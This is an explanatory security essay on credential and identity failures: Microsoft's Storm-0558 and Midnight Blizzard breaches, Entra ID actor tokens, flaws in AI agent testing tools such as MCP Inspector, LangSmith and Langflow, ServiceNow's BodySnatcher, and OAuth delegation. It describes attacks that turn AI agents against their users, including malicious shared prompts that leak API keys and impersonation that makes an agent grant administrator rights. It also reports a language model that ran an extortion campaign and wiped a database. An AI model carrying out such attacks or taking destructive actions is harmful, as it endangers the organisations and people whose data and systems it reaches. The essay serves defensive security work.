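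A consumer key should not have opened government email. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traced the failure to a service introduced in 2018, which published the company's consumer and business keys together. Microsoft's software libraries checked that a signature was genuine, but not whether the key was the right type for the account. The developers of the mail system, which began using the shared service in 2022, wrongly assumed that the libraries checked both.

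#### The crash-dump theory

On 6 September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how the group got the key. It involved a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory that the computer saves when the program fails so that engineers can find out why.

According to Microsoft, its consumer signing system crashed in April 2021, and a timing fault left the signing key in the crash dump, although the software should have removed it. Microsoft's scans did not detect the key. Staff moved the dump from an isolated network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, and Storm-0558 later broke into the account of an engineer who had access to that environment. Microsoft had no logs of the theft, but called this "the most probable mechanism".

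On 12 March 2024 Microsoft corrected the account:

| Published in September 2023 | Corrected in March 2024 |
|---|---|
| A crash dump contained the key | Microsoft had not found a crash dump containing it |
| A timing fault allowed the key into the dump | The fault affected whether a dump could leave the secure environment, not whether it contained the key |
| Moving the dump was consistent with standard practice | Microsoft had not prohibited such moves, so one could have happened |

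Microsoft had recognised soon after publication that the September account was inaccurate, and told the Board in November. It took more than six months to correct the page, and did so only after repeated questions. Microsoft described the errors as "not material", but the Board disagreed because customers could not judge their own risk while they believed Microsoft had found and closed the way in.

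As of March 2024, Microsoft was still investigating and did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. It had considered 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer able to break its encryption. The Board found no evidence that anyone had moved the key improperly, but could not rule out the theft of other keys.

Microsoft still called a broader version of the theory its "leading hypothesis" in the correction. In this version, operational errors let the key leave the secure environment, and the attackers used an engineer's account to reach it in a debugging environment. This is plausible, since Storm-0558 broke into an engineer's account in 2021 and looked for information about identity systems, but Microsoft had no direct evidence connecting that intrusion with the one in 2023. There is much stronger evidence for the missing check in the mail system and the failure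 to retire the key.

Microsoft revoked the key in late June 2023, replaced its other signing keys and updated the libraries to check the type of key automatically. It also improved its scans for secrets in crash dumps and now forbids staff to take the dumps out of the production environment. The crash dump measures are sensible even if no dump was involved.

### The test tenant, November 2023 to March 2024

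In late November 2023, a group Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard got into an account in an old Microsoft test tenant by trying common passwords. A tenant is one organisation's separate area of Microsoft's cloud, with its own accounts and settings. The US and UK governments identify the group as Russia's foreign intelligence service. The account it got into did not require a second check at login.

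This mattered mainly because the tenant contained more than test material. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) explains that the attackers also found an old test application with "elevated access" to the company's corporate environment. They used that application's permissions to let their own applications read employees' mailboxes.

Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024 and disclosed it a week later. The attackers had read a very small percentage of corporate accounts, according to Microsoft (2024), but they included the accounts of senior leaders and of staff in the security and legal departments. The attackers seem to have started by looking for what Microsoft knew about them.

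At that point Microsoft had no evidence that the attackers had reached source code. By March, Microsoft (2024) acknowledged that they had used information from the stolen email to get into some source code repositories and internal systems. Some of the emails contained secrets that customers had shared with Microsoft, and the company was warning those customers as it found the secrets. It had found no evidence that the attackers had compromised the systems it hosts for customers.

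The test application's privileges are uncertain, and Microsoft's guidance does not list them. Andy Robbins, a security specialist, told The Stack he inferred from the guidance that a single permission of a certain type would have let the application give itself full control of the corporate tenant.

Microsoft promised to apply its current security standards to its old systems immediately, even where this disrupted its business. It noted that a similar tenant set up today would have to require a second login check. That check would have made the account harder to enter, but it does not explain why a test application could reach the corporate environment. The application, like Tymshare's compiler, had too much access. If it had been unable to reach the corporate environment, a guessed password should have exposed little beyond the test tenant.

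### Actor tokens in Entra ID, 2025

Entra ID manages logins for organisations that use Microsoft's cloud. Dirk-jan Mollema (2025), in *One Token to rule them all*, described a flaw in it that could have given him control of almost any customer's tenant. He excluded from this claim the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for some governments, which he could not test.

The flaw involved actor tokens, which Microsoft's own services use when they contact each other on a user's behalf. Exchange, the mail service, might use one to create a group a user has requested. For the 24 hours the token lasts, the service holding it can act as any user in the same tenant. The login service does not confirm that the user is present and receives no notice of which user the holder is impersonating. Nobody can revoke the token early, and a customer's own access rules do not apply to it.

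An older interface to the directory of users also failed to check which tenant a token came from. A token from Mollema's test tenant therefore let him act as users of another tenant, including its most powerful administrators. He tried this only between his own tenants. He estimated that an attacker with one token could have collected, within minutes, the information needed to compromise most tenants worldwide.

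Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft had a fix running worldwide three days later. On 6 August, Microsoft also stopped customers' applications from obtaining actor tokens for that interface. It assigned the flaw the identifier CVE-2025-55241 on 4 September, and Mollema published his account on 17 September. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025) gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

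Nobody is known to have exploited the flaw. Microsoft found no abuse in its internal records, and the entry in the public catalogue listed only a proof of concept. Customers could not fully check this, because neither issuing an actor token nor using one to read the directory left a log. Changes usually did leave a record, but it confusingly showed the administrator's username next to the display name of Exchange, because the system had mixed up the user and the service acting for that user.

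Mollema found this useful because defenders could search for the odd combination. A delegation token would record roughly the same information by design.

Mollema thought actor tokens should never have existed in this form, even if the missing check had been in place. Microsoft had written in July about removing such older practices but had not disclosed how many of its services still relied on them.

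### Leaked secrets, forgotten privileges and impersonation tools

The three questions give different answers in each case:

| Case | Who made the request | Whose authority the system used | What got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Callers who had tricked employees out of their logins | The employees', then the account owners' | Control of accounts, private messages, stored data |
| Okta | An intruder with a service account's password | The service account's, then that of customers whose sessions the intruder hijacked | Recordings with live session tokens, and access to five customers |
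| Signing key | Storm-0558, using tokens it had forged | The mailbox owners' | Email from 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts |
| Test tenant | Midnight Blizzard, after guessing a password | The old test application's | Employees' email, some source code, customers' secrets |
| Actor tokens | A researcher using his own tenants | That of any user he named | No customer data, as far as Microsoft could tell |

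Okta's recordings are the clear example of diagnostic data that contained a secret. The intruder did not need to exploit a further flaw in Okta's login service, because the tokens in the recordings were valid. The signing key belongs in the same group only if Microsoft's theory about the debugging environment is correct. If an insider instead copied the key when Microsoft created it, the case did not involve diagnostics.

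The test tenant had kept real privileges. The label "test" was part of the danger, because people tend to protect a system according to what they think it is for, while the harm it can do depends on its permissions. Credentials within reach of a test environment caused trouble again in 2026, during tests of AI models.

Twitter's support tools and Microsoft's actor tokens were both built to act on other people's accounts, so deleting a stray secret could not have fixed either. Their designers had to decide how many accounts one holder could reach, what evidence the holder had to show, and who would see a record of the access.

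A single attack can fall into more than one group. Midnight Blizzard entered through a test system and then found secrets in email, much as Okta's intruder found them in support files.

Only the actor-token flaw is clearly a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. The directory interface had access to every customer's directory. Mollema's token was genuine and came from a tenant he controlled, so there was no stolen login to detect. The interface accepted the token and applied the permissions of a user he had chosen in another tenant. It should have checked that the token and the user belonged to the same tenant.

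The access between customers came from an ordinary missing check, which Microsoft repaired in three days without redesigning anything. But the token's holder could still name any user in its own tenant without showing that the user had asked for anything. After the View As breach, Facebook promised to remove an internal interface with the same weakness.

The mail system's error with the signing key looks similar, because the system also checked that a credential was genuine without checking what it was valid for. The difference is that Storm-0558 forged its tokens. It had no legitimate claim to any token signed with that key, and the mail system treated it as the owner of each mailbox.

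At Twitter, the tools performed actions that the employees' permissions allowed, and the failure was in identifying who was using them. Describing the employees as confused deputies is of little use to a designer, because they handed over their logins instead of carrying out a request, though the term perhaps fits in that they used the company's authority to help a stranger.

Okta's support system also gave access to someone with the right password. Midnight Blizzard had taken over the test application, so the group did not need to trick it into misusing its access.

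### How much access support staff need

Companies defend these tools by arguing that support staff cannot work without them. Twitter said its teams around the world used the tools to help with accounts, review content and respond to reports, and that it granted access only for valid business reasons. When it restricted the tools after the attack, it warned that support requests, reports of abusive posts and developer applications would take longer to process. The restrictions also disrupted the feature that let users download their own data.

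This is good evidence that the staff needed some access. Allman's back door in sendmail shows that refusing access altogether can also make a system less safe. But an employee can help one user without being able to reset anyone's password at any time. A tool could open one account when its owner asks for help, close it when the case ends, and require a second employee to approve changes to a head of state's account. That would slow down some requests, but it would also have made four employees' logins much less useful to an attacker.

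Microsoft's advice after the test-tenant intrusion shows that narrower access is practical for programs as well. Video-conferencing and customer-management software sometimes has permission to act as the owner of a mailbox. If an administrator sets this up carelessly, the program can reach every mailbox in the organisation. Microsoft recommended removing unneeded permissions of this kind and otherwise limiting each program to the mailboxes it serves.

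The defence is weaker for recordings and crash dumps, because an engineer often needs to know that a browser sent a token but rarely needs a token that still works. Removing secrets before upload therefore does little to hinder diagnosis in most cases. Okta advised its customers to do this themselves, but they were already dealing with a fault and might not recognise every credential in a long file. A support system that removed credentials automatically would be more reliable.

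Automatic removal still misses some secrets. Microsoft acknowledged in its March 2024 correction that its investigations had found limitations in its credential-scanning technology. It makes sense to assume that some secrets will get through and to make sure they soon stop working. A customer can do this by ending the recorded session before sending the file. Okta's check for a change of network helps if the customer forgets, but it covered only administrators, and only where the customer had enabled it.

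The stolen signing key is the best argument for short-lived credentials. The Board concluded that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing keys, by hand or automatically. That would have stopped this attack even if no one knew how the key was stolen. But replacing keys is also risky, as the 2021 outage showed, and Microsoft stopped doing it to keep the service running. It would have been better to automate the process, as Microsoft had already done for business accounts.

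A short lifetime does not make up for excessive permissions. An actor token expired after 24 hours, far sooner than a key that worked for seven years, but Mollema needed only minutes. Limiting each such token to one user and one task would help more than cutting its lifetime to one hour.

Logging affects how long a theft continues and whether anyone can reconstruct it, though it cannot prevent one. The State Department discovered the theft of its email in June 2023 because it had paid for a more expensive licence that recorded access to individual messages, and had written its own alerts for unusual activity. The Commerce Department lacked the licence. Microsoft turned on the extra logging after the attack but could not supply detailed records of earlier activity.

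The Board recommended that cloud companies provide adequate logs by default at no extra charge. Customers would still have to use them, and the Board heard that few organisations analysed this log in detail because of its volume. Smaller organisations would find it difficult to analyse it at all.

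## Debugging and preview tools for AI agents, 2025 to 2026

Building an AI agent takes a lot of trial and error. A developer writes instructions for a language model, connects it to tools such as a customer database, gives it a sample task and looks at the result. If the agent gives a customer the wrong delivery date, the fault could be in the instructions, the model or the database query, and the answer alone seldom shows which. Testing tools therefore keep a trace, a log of what the model received, which tools it called and what they returned.

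A testing tool needs a lot of access. It needs a key for the model, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic use it to decide whom to bill. It needs connections to data, preferably real data, since an agent that works on invented customer records may fail on real ones. It often needs to start programs too, because many of an agent's tools are programs on the developer's own machine. The traces keep copies of whatever passes through the tool. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hack the AI Brain*, they can include database queries, an agent's private instructions and customer records. The traces carry much the same risk as the browser recordings that customers sent to Okta.

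Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI models to tools and data. For example, a developer can write an MCP server, a program that makes a calendar's functions available in the standard form, and any agent that supports MCP can then use them. An MCP server can run on a remote machine, or the agent's software can start it on the agent's own machine.

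### MCP Inspector

Anthropic supplies MCP Inspector, a tool for testing MCP servers. A page in the developer's browser shows the server's functions and lets the developer try them. A proxy, usually on the developer's machine, passes messages between the page and the server. If the server is local, the proxy first starts it by running whatever program the page specifies.

Before version 0.14.1, the MCP Inspector proxy did not check who was sending it requests. *CVE-2025-49596 Detail* (NVD, 2025), the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists its severity as 9.4 out of 10. By default the proxy accepted connections from other machines, so anyone on the same office network could have told it to run a program. In *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, written for the security company Oligo, Lumelsky (2025) also reported finding copies that were open to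 the whole internet.

Blocking connections from other machines would not have been enough to protect developers, because a web page can ask the browser on a developer's own computer to contact services running there. Browsers restrict such requests unless the receiving service allows them, and the Inspector's proxy allowed them from any site. A developer who opened a malicious page while the Inspector was running could have lost control of the machine without clicking on anything. Lumelsky's demonstration relied on a 19-year-old browser flaw that Chrome and Firefox had still not fixed. The security company Tenable described a version of the attack that did not need the flaw.

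The network attack repeats the mistake in sendmail's debug option, which gave strangers a tester's powers. The web page attack is closer to a confused deputy, because the browser used its access to programs on the developer's machine on behalf of a page whose author had no such access. The proxy then ran whatever program the page's author chose with the developer's permissions, so an attacker could have taken any file or key the developer could read.

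In version 0.14.1, the proxy creates a secret token for each session and by default refuses requests that lack it. It also listens only to the developer's machine and accepts browser requests only from the Inspector's page. As in Hardy's remedy, naming a program is no longer enough to run it. Developers can turn off the token check with a setting whose name includes "dangerously".

Oligo and Tenable each presented the flaw as their own discovery. Tenable's *Anthropic MCP Inspector Remote Code Execution* dates its first contact with Anthropic to 6 March 2025. Tenable and Anthropic then spent nearly three weeks discussing whose disclosure rules would apply, because Tenable's policy conflicted with that of HackerOne, the reporting service Anthropic wanted it to use. Tenable sent the details on 26 March. Oligo reported the flaw on 18 April, and according to Lumelsky, Anthropic replied that another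 researcher had reported it on 26 March. GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) credits Rémy Marot of Tenable. Tenable therefore reported the flaw first, and Oligo seems to have found it independently. Tenable later said that some of the publicity had not mentioned its role.

Lumelsky thanked Anthropic for "promptly fixing" the flaw, but Anthropic did not confirm the fix until 13 June. That was 79 days after it received Tenable's details and a week after Tenable told it that information about the flaw was already public.

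Tenable counted more than 38,000 weekly downloads of the Inspector and more than 4,000 GitHub stars. These figures don't show how many people were at risk, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly and the web attack worked only while the Inspector was running. However, some projects had their own copies of the Inspector, which developers had to update separately.

Both companies showed that the attack worked, but there is no sign that anyone used it to steal anything. OpenCVE's *MCP Inspector proxy server lacks authentication between the Inspector client and proxy* (2025) lists exploitation as "none".

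The Inspector had another serious flaw later in 2025. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Modelcontextprotocol/Inspector package* explains that when a developer connected to an untrusted MCP server, the server could insert code into the Inspector's page and use the proxy to run programs. A session token probably offers little protection, because the request comes from the page that is supposed to have the token. Developers are also most likely to connect to an unvetted server during testing. In January 2026, OSV's *GHSA-232v-j27c-5pp6* (2026) recorded a flaw in MCPJam inspector, another tool for developing MCP servers, and rated it 9.8. That flaw was much like the Inspector's first one.

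### Trying out a shared agent

LangSmith, a service from the company LangChain for testing and monitoring agents, has a public library where people share prompts and agents. Visitors can try one before deciding whether to copy it. In 2025 the security company Noma publicised a flaw in this trial feature. The flaw, which Noma named AgentSmith, had a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

The settings of a shared agent could include the address of the server that runs the model, which is useful because developers often want to test one prompt against models from several suppliers. But The Hacker News explained that an agent's author could enter the address of a server they controlled. When visitors tried the agent, their messages, uploaded files and OpenAI keys went through that server. The agent could still appear to work, because the server could pass the messages on to a real model.

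The author could have used the key to run up the visitor's bill or access the visitor's OpenAI account. If the visitor copied the agent for use at work, the copy included the author's address and the leak continued.

On LangSmith, the agent's author chose the destination and the tester supplied the key. This reverses the roles at Tymshare, where the customer chose the file and the company supplied the authority. The four conditions in *Proof-of-Continuity* fit the LangSmith case only loosely, because they assume that the person without the privilege sends the request, whereas the agent's author only had to publish the agent and wait for someone to test it.

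Noma reported the flaw on 29 October 2024, and LangChain deployed a fix on 6 November. Accounts of the fix differ. The Hacker News mentioned a change to LangChain's servers and a warning for anyone copying an agent with a custom address. BeyondMachines' *LangChain patches vulnerability called "AgentSmith" that exposed API Keys and user data* described the fix as a set of warnings, including banners on the agents' description pages.

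LangChain said the AgentSmith flaw had affected "only users who actively chose to interact with malicious public prompts". This statement does not establish whether there were any such users, and it is a little unfair to them, since a visitor could not easily have known that an agent was malicious. LangChain also said the flaw did not affect enterprise deployments, which would be true only if nobody had copied a malicious agent into one. The Hacker News described what an attacker could capture but named no victims, so AgentSmith counts as a demonstrated flaw.

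A similar weakness became public in May 2026, in the library that programs use to fetch prompts from LangSmith. NVD's *CVE-2026-45134 Detail* (2026) explains that older versions did not distinguish a stranger's public prompt from one belonging to the developer's own organisation. Besides text, a LangSmith prompt can specify which server receives the model's traffic. OSV's fuller advisory, *PYSEC-2026-2582* (2026), warns that requests to that server may include credentials, and tells developers to treat prompts as "executable configuration". It describes possible effects and reports no attacks.

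This time LangChain went beyond a warning, and the library now refuses to fetch public prompts unless the developer turns on an option that, like the Inspector's, has "dangerously" in its name. Poulsen had objected to vendors shipping sendmail with its debug option on, and a safe default addresses that problem better than a warning banner, which people soon learn to ignore. The library still accepts prompts from the developer's own organisation without this option, so an attacker who steals a colleague's key could plant a malicious prompt there. The advisory therefore recommends that organisations review prompts as carefully as code.

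### A debugging page that sent its token elsewhere

LangSmith also has a debugging page called Studio. Some developers run an agent on their own machine while using Studio through their LangSmith account, so LangChain let a link to the page specify which server Studio should contact. Miggo Security found that Studio accepted any address and sent the user's session token to it. If a logged-in developer opened a malicious web page, that page could load Studio with the attacker's address, and the attacker would receive the token.

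The token expired after five minutes, but until then the attacker could have acted as the account's owner. A script could have copied many traces in that time, and Miggo noted that traces often contain raw data from internal databases even though LangSmith can mask some of it.

Miggo reported the flaw, CVE-2026-25750, on 1 December 2025. LangChain fixed its hosted service by 15 December and released a patch for self-hosted customers on 20 December. Studio now contacts only addresses the user has approved in the account settings. LangChain said in an advisory on 7 January 2026 that it had found no evidence of exploitation.

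Facebook's View As had put the wrong person's token into a page, whereas Studio had the right person's token but sent it to the wrong place. Limiting where the page can send a token fixes this flaw, but Miggo also advised companies to remove sensitive data before it reaches a monitoring service. That would reduce the loss from any future break-in, though removing too much makes a trace less useful for finding faults.

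### Langflow

Attackers have exploited several flaws in Langflow, an open-source program for building agents. Users arrange boxes containing Python code on a screen and connect them into a structure called a flow.

Langflow had a function for checking whether the code a user wrote for a component was valid. The function could execute the code it was supposed to check, so anyone who could reach the server could run code there without logging in. GCVE (2025), a public database that reproduces official records, lists the flaw as CVE-2025-3248, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. Langflow fixed it in version 1.3.0 by requiring a login, which is a reasonable fix for a program whose legitimate users are supposed to write and run code.

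The second flaw, CVE-2026-33017, could not be fixed by requiring a login, because Langflow lets people make a flow public so that anyone can run it without an account. The function that prepares a public flow also let callers send their own version of it, which the server used in place of the one its owner had saved. The server ran any code in that version without a sandbox (GCVE, 2026). The record lists a severity of 9.3, or 9.8 on an older scale.

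The owner had allowed strangers to run a particular flow on the server, but not to decide what it did. Langflow used the server's authority to run code that a stranger had chosen, so this flaw is a clearer example of a confused deputy than the missing login in the code check. The server should run only the version of the flow that its owner saved.

Attackers have exploited both flaws, according to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which added the code-check flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 5 May 2025 and the public-flow flaw on 25 March 2026. The entries do not name victims or list what they lost.

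Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) describes attacks on decoy Langflow servers that the cloud security company set up within hours of the advisory on 17 March 2026. The first attempts came about 20 hours after the advisory, although nobody had yet published code for the attack. The advisory had apparently given enough detail for attackers to write their own.

Sysdig recorded attacks on decoy Langflow servers from six internet addresses over 48 hours, though it suspected fewer than six attackers. Four of the addresses only checked whether the servers were vulnerable. The most advanced attacker copied the settings and configuration files where Langflow servers usually keep database passwords and keys for models and cloud services. This is good evidence of what attackers wanted, but not of harm to real systems. In its summary, Sysdig claims that the stolen credentials "provided access to connected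 databases", which goes further than the observations it describes.

The clearest case of real damage involved the older flaw. Sysdig documented an extortion campaign, which it named JadePuffer, that entered through an exposed Langflow server. A language model ran the campaign from start to finish, and Sysdig considers it the first documented case of its kind. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model harvested credentials, moved further into the network, and encrypted and wiped a company's production database, which was the target. News of the attack came in July 2026, about 15 months after the flaw became public. CISA now lists the flaw's use in ransomware as "Known".

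On 26 March 2026, Engelberg and Ouzan (2026) warned in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017* that attackers could still exploit the public-flow flaw in version 1.8.2, which public sources described as patched. Version 1.9.0, which did fix the flaw, was not yet available, though CISA had set a deadline of 8 April for dealing with it. The official record was still inconsistent months later. Its description gives 1.9.0 as the fixed version, but its machine-readable field marks only versions before 1.8.2 as vulnerable. A scanner that relied on this field could wrongly report a server running 1.8.2 as safe.

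CISA added two more Langflow flaws to its catalogue in 2026. The Hacker News (2026) describes the one added in May as an origin validation error, meaning that Langflow did not properly check which site a request came from. MCP Inspector had a similar flaw. The other, which ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported in August, let attackers run code without logging in. It affected versions up to 1.10.0, so servers updated only to 1.9.0 were exposed again.

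### Are these ordinary web bugs?

A web security specialist could object that none of this has much to do with AI. The official records classify the flaws under general headings that could apply to any web software:

| Flaw | Weakness in the official record | Known use by attackers |
|---|---|---|
| MCP Inspector's proxy | Missing authentication | None recorded |
| LangSmith's public prompts, 2026 | Rebuilding program objects from untrusted data | None reported in the advisory |
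| Langflow's code check | Missing authentication, code injection | Yes, including ransomware |
| Langflow's public flows | Missing authentication, code injection | Yes |

The objection is right about the causes, since none of these cases depended on prompt injection or any other way of tricking a language model. JadePuffer used a model, but it was the attacker's, and a person could have exploited the same vulnerability. The fixes are also familiar. Lumelsky compared the Inspector's new token to the one in Jupyter, a program for writing and running code in a browser.

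A compromised testing tool can do more damage when it is used with AI agents. An agent that can reach only one system is of limited use, so developers connect it to several, and the testing tool ends up with credentials for all of them. Sysdig listed databases, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud among the services for which Langflow servers hold credentials. Traces can also expose data, because they copy it out of systems that have their own access rules. An employee who is not allowed to open the personnel database might still be able to read its contents in a trace of an agent that has access.

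Agents also make it harder to tell content from software. Most developers know that running a stranger's program is risky, but trying a stranger's prompt seems more like reading a document. In 2024, LangChain dealt with a malicious server address in a shared agent, yet its library kept fetching strangers' prompts without any special check until 2026.

Sysdig suggested another difference: data science teams run many Langflow servers and may install updates more slowly than the staff who maintain a company's main systems. This is plausible, but Sysdig gave no figures and sells products that detect such attacks.

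These differences are not unique to agents. The automated systems that companies have long used to build and test ordinary software can also hold powerful credentials and run other people's code. Agents make this arrangement common among people who may only want to try out a chatbot.

Developers can limit the damage from an attack by giving a testing tool its own model API key with a low spending limit, and accounts that cannot reach live systems. With these precautions, a tester would have lost little money to AgentSmith, but the attacker could still have taken any messages and files sent to the agent. These precautions would have helped less against the Inspector flaw, because an attacker who controlled the developer's machine could also have taken credentials kept out of the test.

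## AI agents that act under a user's identity, 2025 to 2026

Once developers have finished testing an agent, the company has to decide whose permissions it will use at work. Suppose an agent answers employees' questions about pay and holidays and can file requests for them. It has to log in to the personnel system as somebody, and the company has four main choices:

| The agent runs as | What it can reach | Whom the personnel system's log names |
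|---|---|---|
| The employee who is asking | Whatever that employee can reach | The employee |
| Its builder | Whatever the builder can reach, whoever is asking | The builder |
| A shared service account | Whatever any program on that account needs | The account |
| Its own identity | Whatever the company has granted this agent | The agent, plus the employee if the company records both |

An agent that acts under an employee's identity can't show an intern the payroll, because the personnel system applies its existing rules for interns. But the agent gets all of the employee's permissions when it may need only one or two. A payroll manager who asks the agent about her holidays also gives it the power to change salaries. If a salary then changes, the log shows the manager's name whether she or the agent changed it.

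An agent often runs as its builder because she connected her own account to get a prototype working. Anyone she shares the agent with can then use her access. An intern can ask it for the payroll, and the lookup is logged under the builder's name. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem, with the builder's permissions in place of Tymshare's. Closing the builder's account when she leaves the company also breaks the agent.

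A shared service account avoids the problem of departing staff, but it collects the permissions of every program that uses it, and its log entries do not show which program acted. The personnel system can also no longer distinguish between employees, so the agent has to decide what each one may see.

Giving an agent its own identity makes the audit log clearer and lets the company withdraw that agent's access without affecting anything else. CISA and its partner agencies recommend this, along with narrow permissions for each agent, in guidance reported by Enterprise Security Tech. They warn that a compromised agent with excessive permissions could approve payments or change contracts while appearing legitimate in the log.

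Giving the agent its own identity is not enough, though. An agent that serves all staff needs access to everyone's records, so it can still show the intern the payroll. To prevent that, each request has to carry the employee's identity as well as the agent's, and the personnel system has to check both.

### BodySnatcher

ServiceNow sells organisations software for internal work such as ordering hardware and handling IT support requests. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, also works inside Slack and Microsoft Teams, so employees can use it without logging in to ServiceNow. In October 2025 the security company AppOmni found a flaw in it, CVE-2025-12420, which it named BodySnatcher. The flaw let an outsider use the chatbot as any employee whose email address they knew.

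When a message arrives from outside, ServiceNow has to identify the connection that sent it and the employee who wrote it. The connection, such as a company's Slack integration, authenticates with a secret. A feature called auto-linking then matches the person to a ServiceNow account, and the chatbot treats everything in the conversation as coming from that account.

ServiceNow later added connections that let outside AI agents communicate with its own. According to AppOmni, these connections used the same unchanging secret for every customer. Auto-linking on them also accepted an email address alone as proof of identity. An outsider with the secret and an administrator's email address could therefore hold a conversation as the administrator, bypassing the company's usual login protections.

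Either fault alone would have done much less harm. An outsider who presented the shared secret would have remained an unknown visitor if the linking had been stricter. If each customer had had its own secret, an outsider would have had to steal that customer's secret first.

AppOmni considered the risk from the two faults together "relatively minimal" at this stage. An outsider could have sent support staff a misleading message in an administrator's name, but any reply went to an address the outsider did not control.

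The AI agents made the impersonation far more useful to an attacker. They could be started through the same connection, and they worked with the permissions of the account ServiceNow had linked. AppOmni found that an agent only needed to be active to run outside testing, although people had generally believed that it had to be deployed to a channel first. One example agent shipped with the product could create almost any kind of record, including user accounts and grants of administrator rights. AppOmni showed that an outsider could use it to become an administrator. The agent asked the person in the conversation to confirm changes before it made them, so the impostor could approve them.

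AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. On 30 October, ServiceNow repaired most of the systems it hosts by replacing the secret and removing the example agent. Customers who ran the software themselves had to install an update. According to AppOmni's timeline, ServiceNow also emailed customers on 30 October, but Underhill (2026), in *ServiceNow AI Flaw Allows Unauthenticated User Impersonation*, dates the broader notification to January. The public advisory came out on 12 January 2026, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *ServiceNow security advisory (AV26-022)* (2026). INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) gives the severity as 9.3 out of 10 on the current scale and 9.8 on the older one.

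CyberScoop reported that ServiceNow had no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw before the fix, and GCVE reproduces an official assessment that lists exploitation as "none". These reports are not conclusive, because ServiceNow handled an impostor's conversation as the real user's, so misuse may have been hard to recognise afterwards.

#### Did the agents make it worse?

AppOmni argues that AI agents "significantly amplify the impact of traditional security flaws", and calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. AppOmni sells security products, and the same article advertises one that protects ServiceNow's agents. It also says that nearly half of its Fortune 100 customers use the two affected applications. This figure covers only AppOmni's own clients and does not show how many of them had a vulnerable setup.

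This case supports the narrower claim well. Without the agents, an attacker could use the false identity only to send a one-way message, but the agents let the attacker use it to get an administrator account. However, an ordinary program that could create any record for any linked user would have done the same damage. Nobody had to trick the language model, which carried out a request that ServiceNow had attributed to an administrator. The example agent was dangerous because it had general-purpose access to the database. Agents make this kind of access more common because a company that wants one assistant to handle many requests has to give it broad tools.

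GCVE lists the weakness as execution with unnecessary privileges, which fits the example agent but leaves out the false identity that came first. ServiceNow misidentified who was asking, so BodySnatcher was not a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. A better identity check would have stopped it, and AppOmni's main advice is to require a second login check whenever a connection links an outside person to an account. AppOmni warns that changing the setting is not enough, because the linking script must also carry out the check. It also recommends reviewing agents before deployment and switching off unused ones.

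### A token that names the agent

An email address identifies a person but doesn't show that the person asked for anything. Facebook's View As and Microsoft's actor tokens had a similar weakness, because a program could act as a user just by naming that user. OAuth token exchange, the standard by Jones and colleagues that distinguishes impersonation from delegation, requires a program to present a token representing the user before the login service will issue a new one.

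Suppose Bob asks a scheduling agent to find a free hour next week. His own token lets him read and change his calendar and send email. For delegation, the agent gives the login service two tokens, one representing Bob and one representing itself, and asks for permission to read the calendar. For impersonation, it presents only Bob's. The login service could then issue either of these:

| Field in the new token | Delegation | Impersonation |
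|---|---|---|
| Subject (`sub`): whose rights are in use | bob@example.com | bob@example.com |
| Actor (`act`): who is using them | scheduler@example.com | Absent |
| Audience (`aud`): where the token is valid | The calendar service | The calendar service |
| Permission (`scope`) | Read the calendar | Read the calendar |
| Expiry (`exp`) | Five minutes from now | Five minutes from now |

Both tokens prevent the agent from accessing Bob's email or changing his calendar. They differ only in the actor field. With the delegation token, the calendar service can record that the scheduling agent read Bob's calendar, and it can refuse agents the company does not allow there. With the impersonation token, the service cannot distinguish the agent from Bob.

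Delegation narrows an agent's permissions only if the agent requests fewer of them or the login service requires it. In the standard's full examples, one for delegation and one for impersonation, the new token has every permission the old one had. Jones and colleagues recommend limited permissions and short token lifetimes because letting one party use another's rights always creates some potential for abuse.

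Bob's token can also list the parties allowed to act for him, in a field called `may_act`. The login service can check this field before issuing a new token, so a program that has obtained Bob's token may be unable to exchange it. This protection depends on the login service making callers prove who they are. The standard makes that proof optional, with a warning that without it, anyone holding a stolen token could exchange it for other tokens.

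Cancelling Bob's original token does not necessarily cancel the agent's. Under the standard, the exchange is a single event that creates no lasting link between the two tokens, and implementers decide whether cancelling the first also cancels the second. A company that wants to stop an agent quickly therefore needs short-lived agent tokens or a separate way to revoke them.

Permissions are harder to control in longer chains of agents. If the scheduling agent hands the job to a travel agent, a new token can name the travel agent as the current actor and list the scheduling agent as an earlier one. But the standard requires the service receiving the token to base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed for information only. If the company trusts the scheduling agent less than the travel agent, that lower trust may therefore not affect the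 decision, unless the login service narrows the permissions at each token exchange.

### Testing an agent as another employee

Companies also have to decide whose identity an agent uses during testing. Before releasing the agent for pay and holidays, a developer may want to know what it would show an intern, a manager and someone in payroll. The developer's own account is a poor guide if it has more access than most employees.

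The quickest test is to tell the language model that it is talking to an intern. This may change the answer, but not which records the agent can read. The model may refuse to discuss salaries while the agent's account can still read them all, so the test can pass even though nothing in the personnel system protects the data.

Running the agent with a real intern's permissions tests the access rules properly, but it also shows the developer the intern's pay and leaves a copy in the trace. View As only had to show how a profile looked to someone else. This agent can also file requests, so a careless test could submit a real leave application in the intern's name. If the testing tool obtains the intern's token and passes it to the agent, a fault in any connected tool could expose the token.

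An invented employee is usually the better choice. The company gives a test account the same role as an intern and fills it with made-up records, so the personnel system applies its real rules without exposing anyone's data. The account should have no other privileges, or it could become a risk like Microsoft's old test tenant. It will not reveal faults that, like the flaw in View As, depend on a particular person's records.

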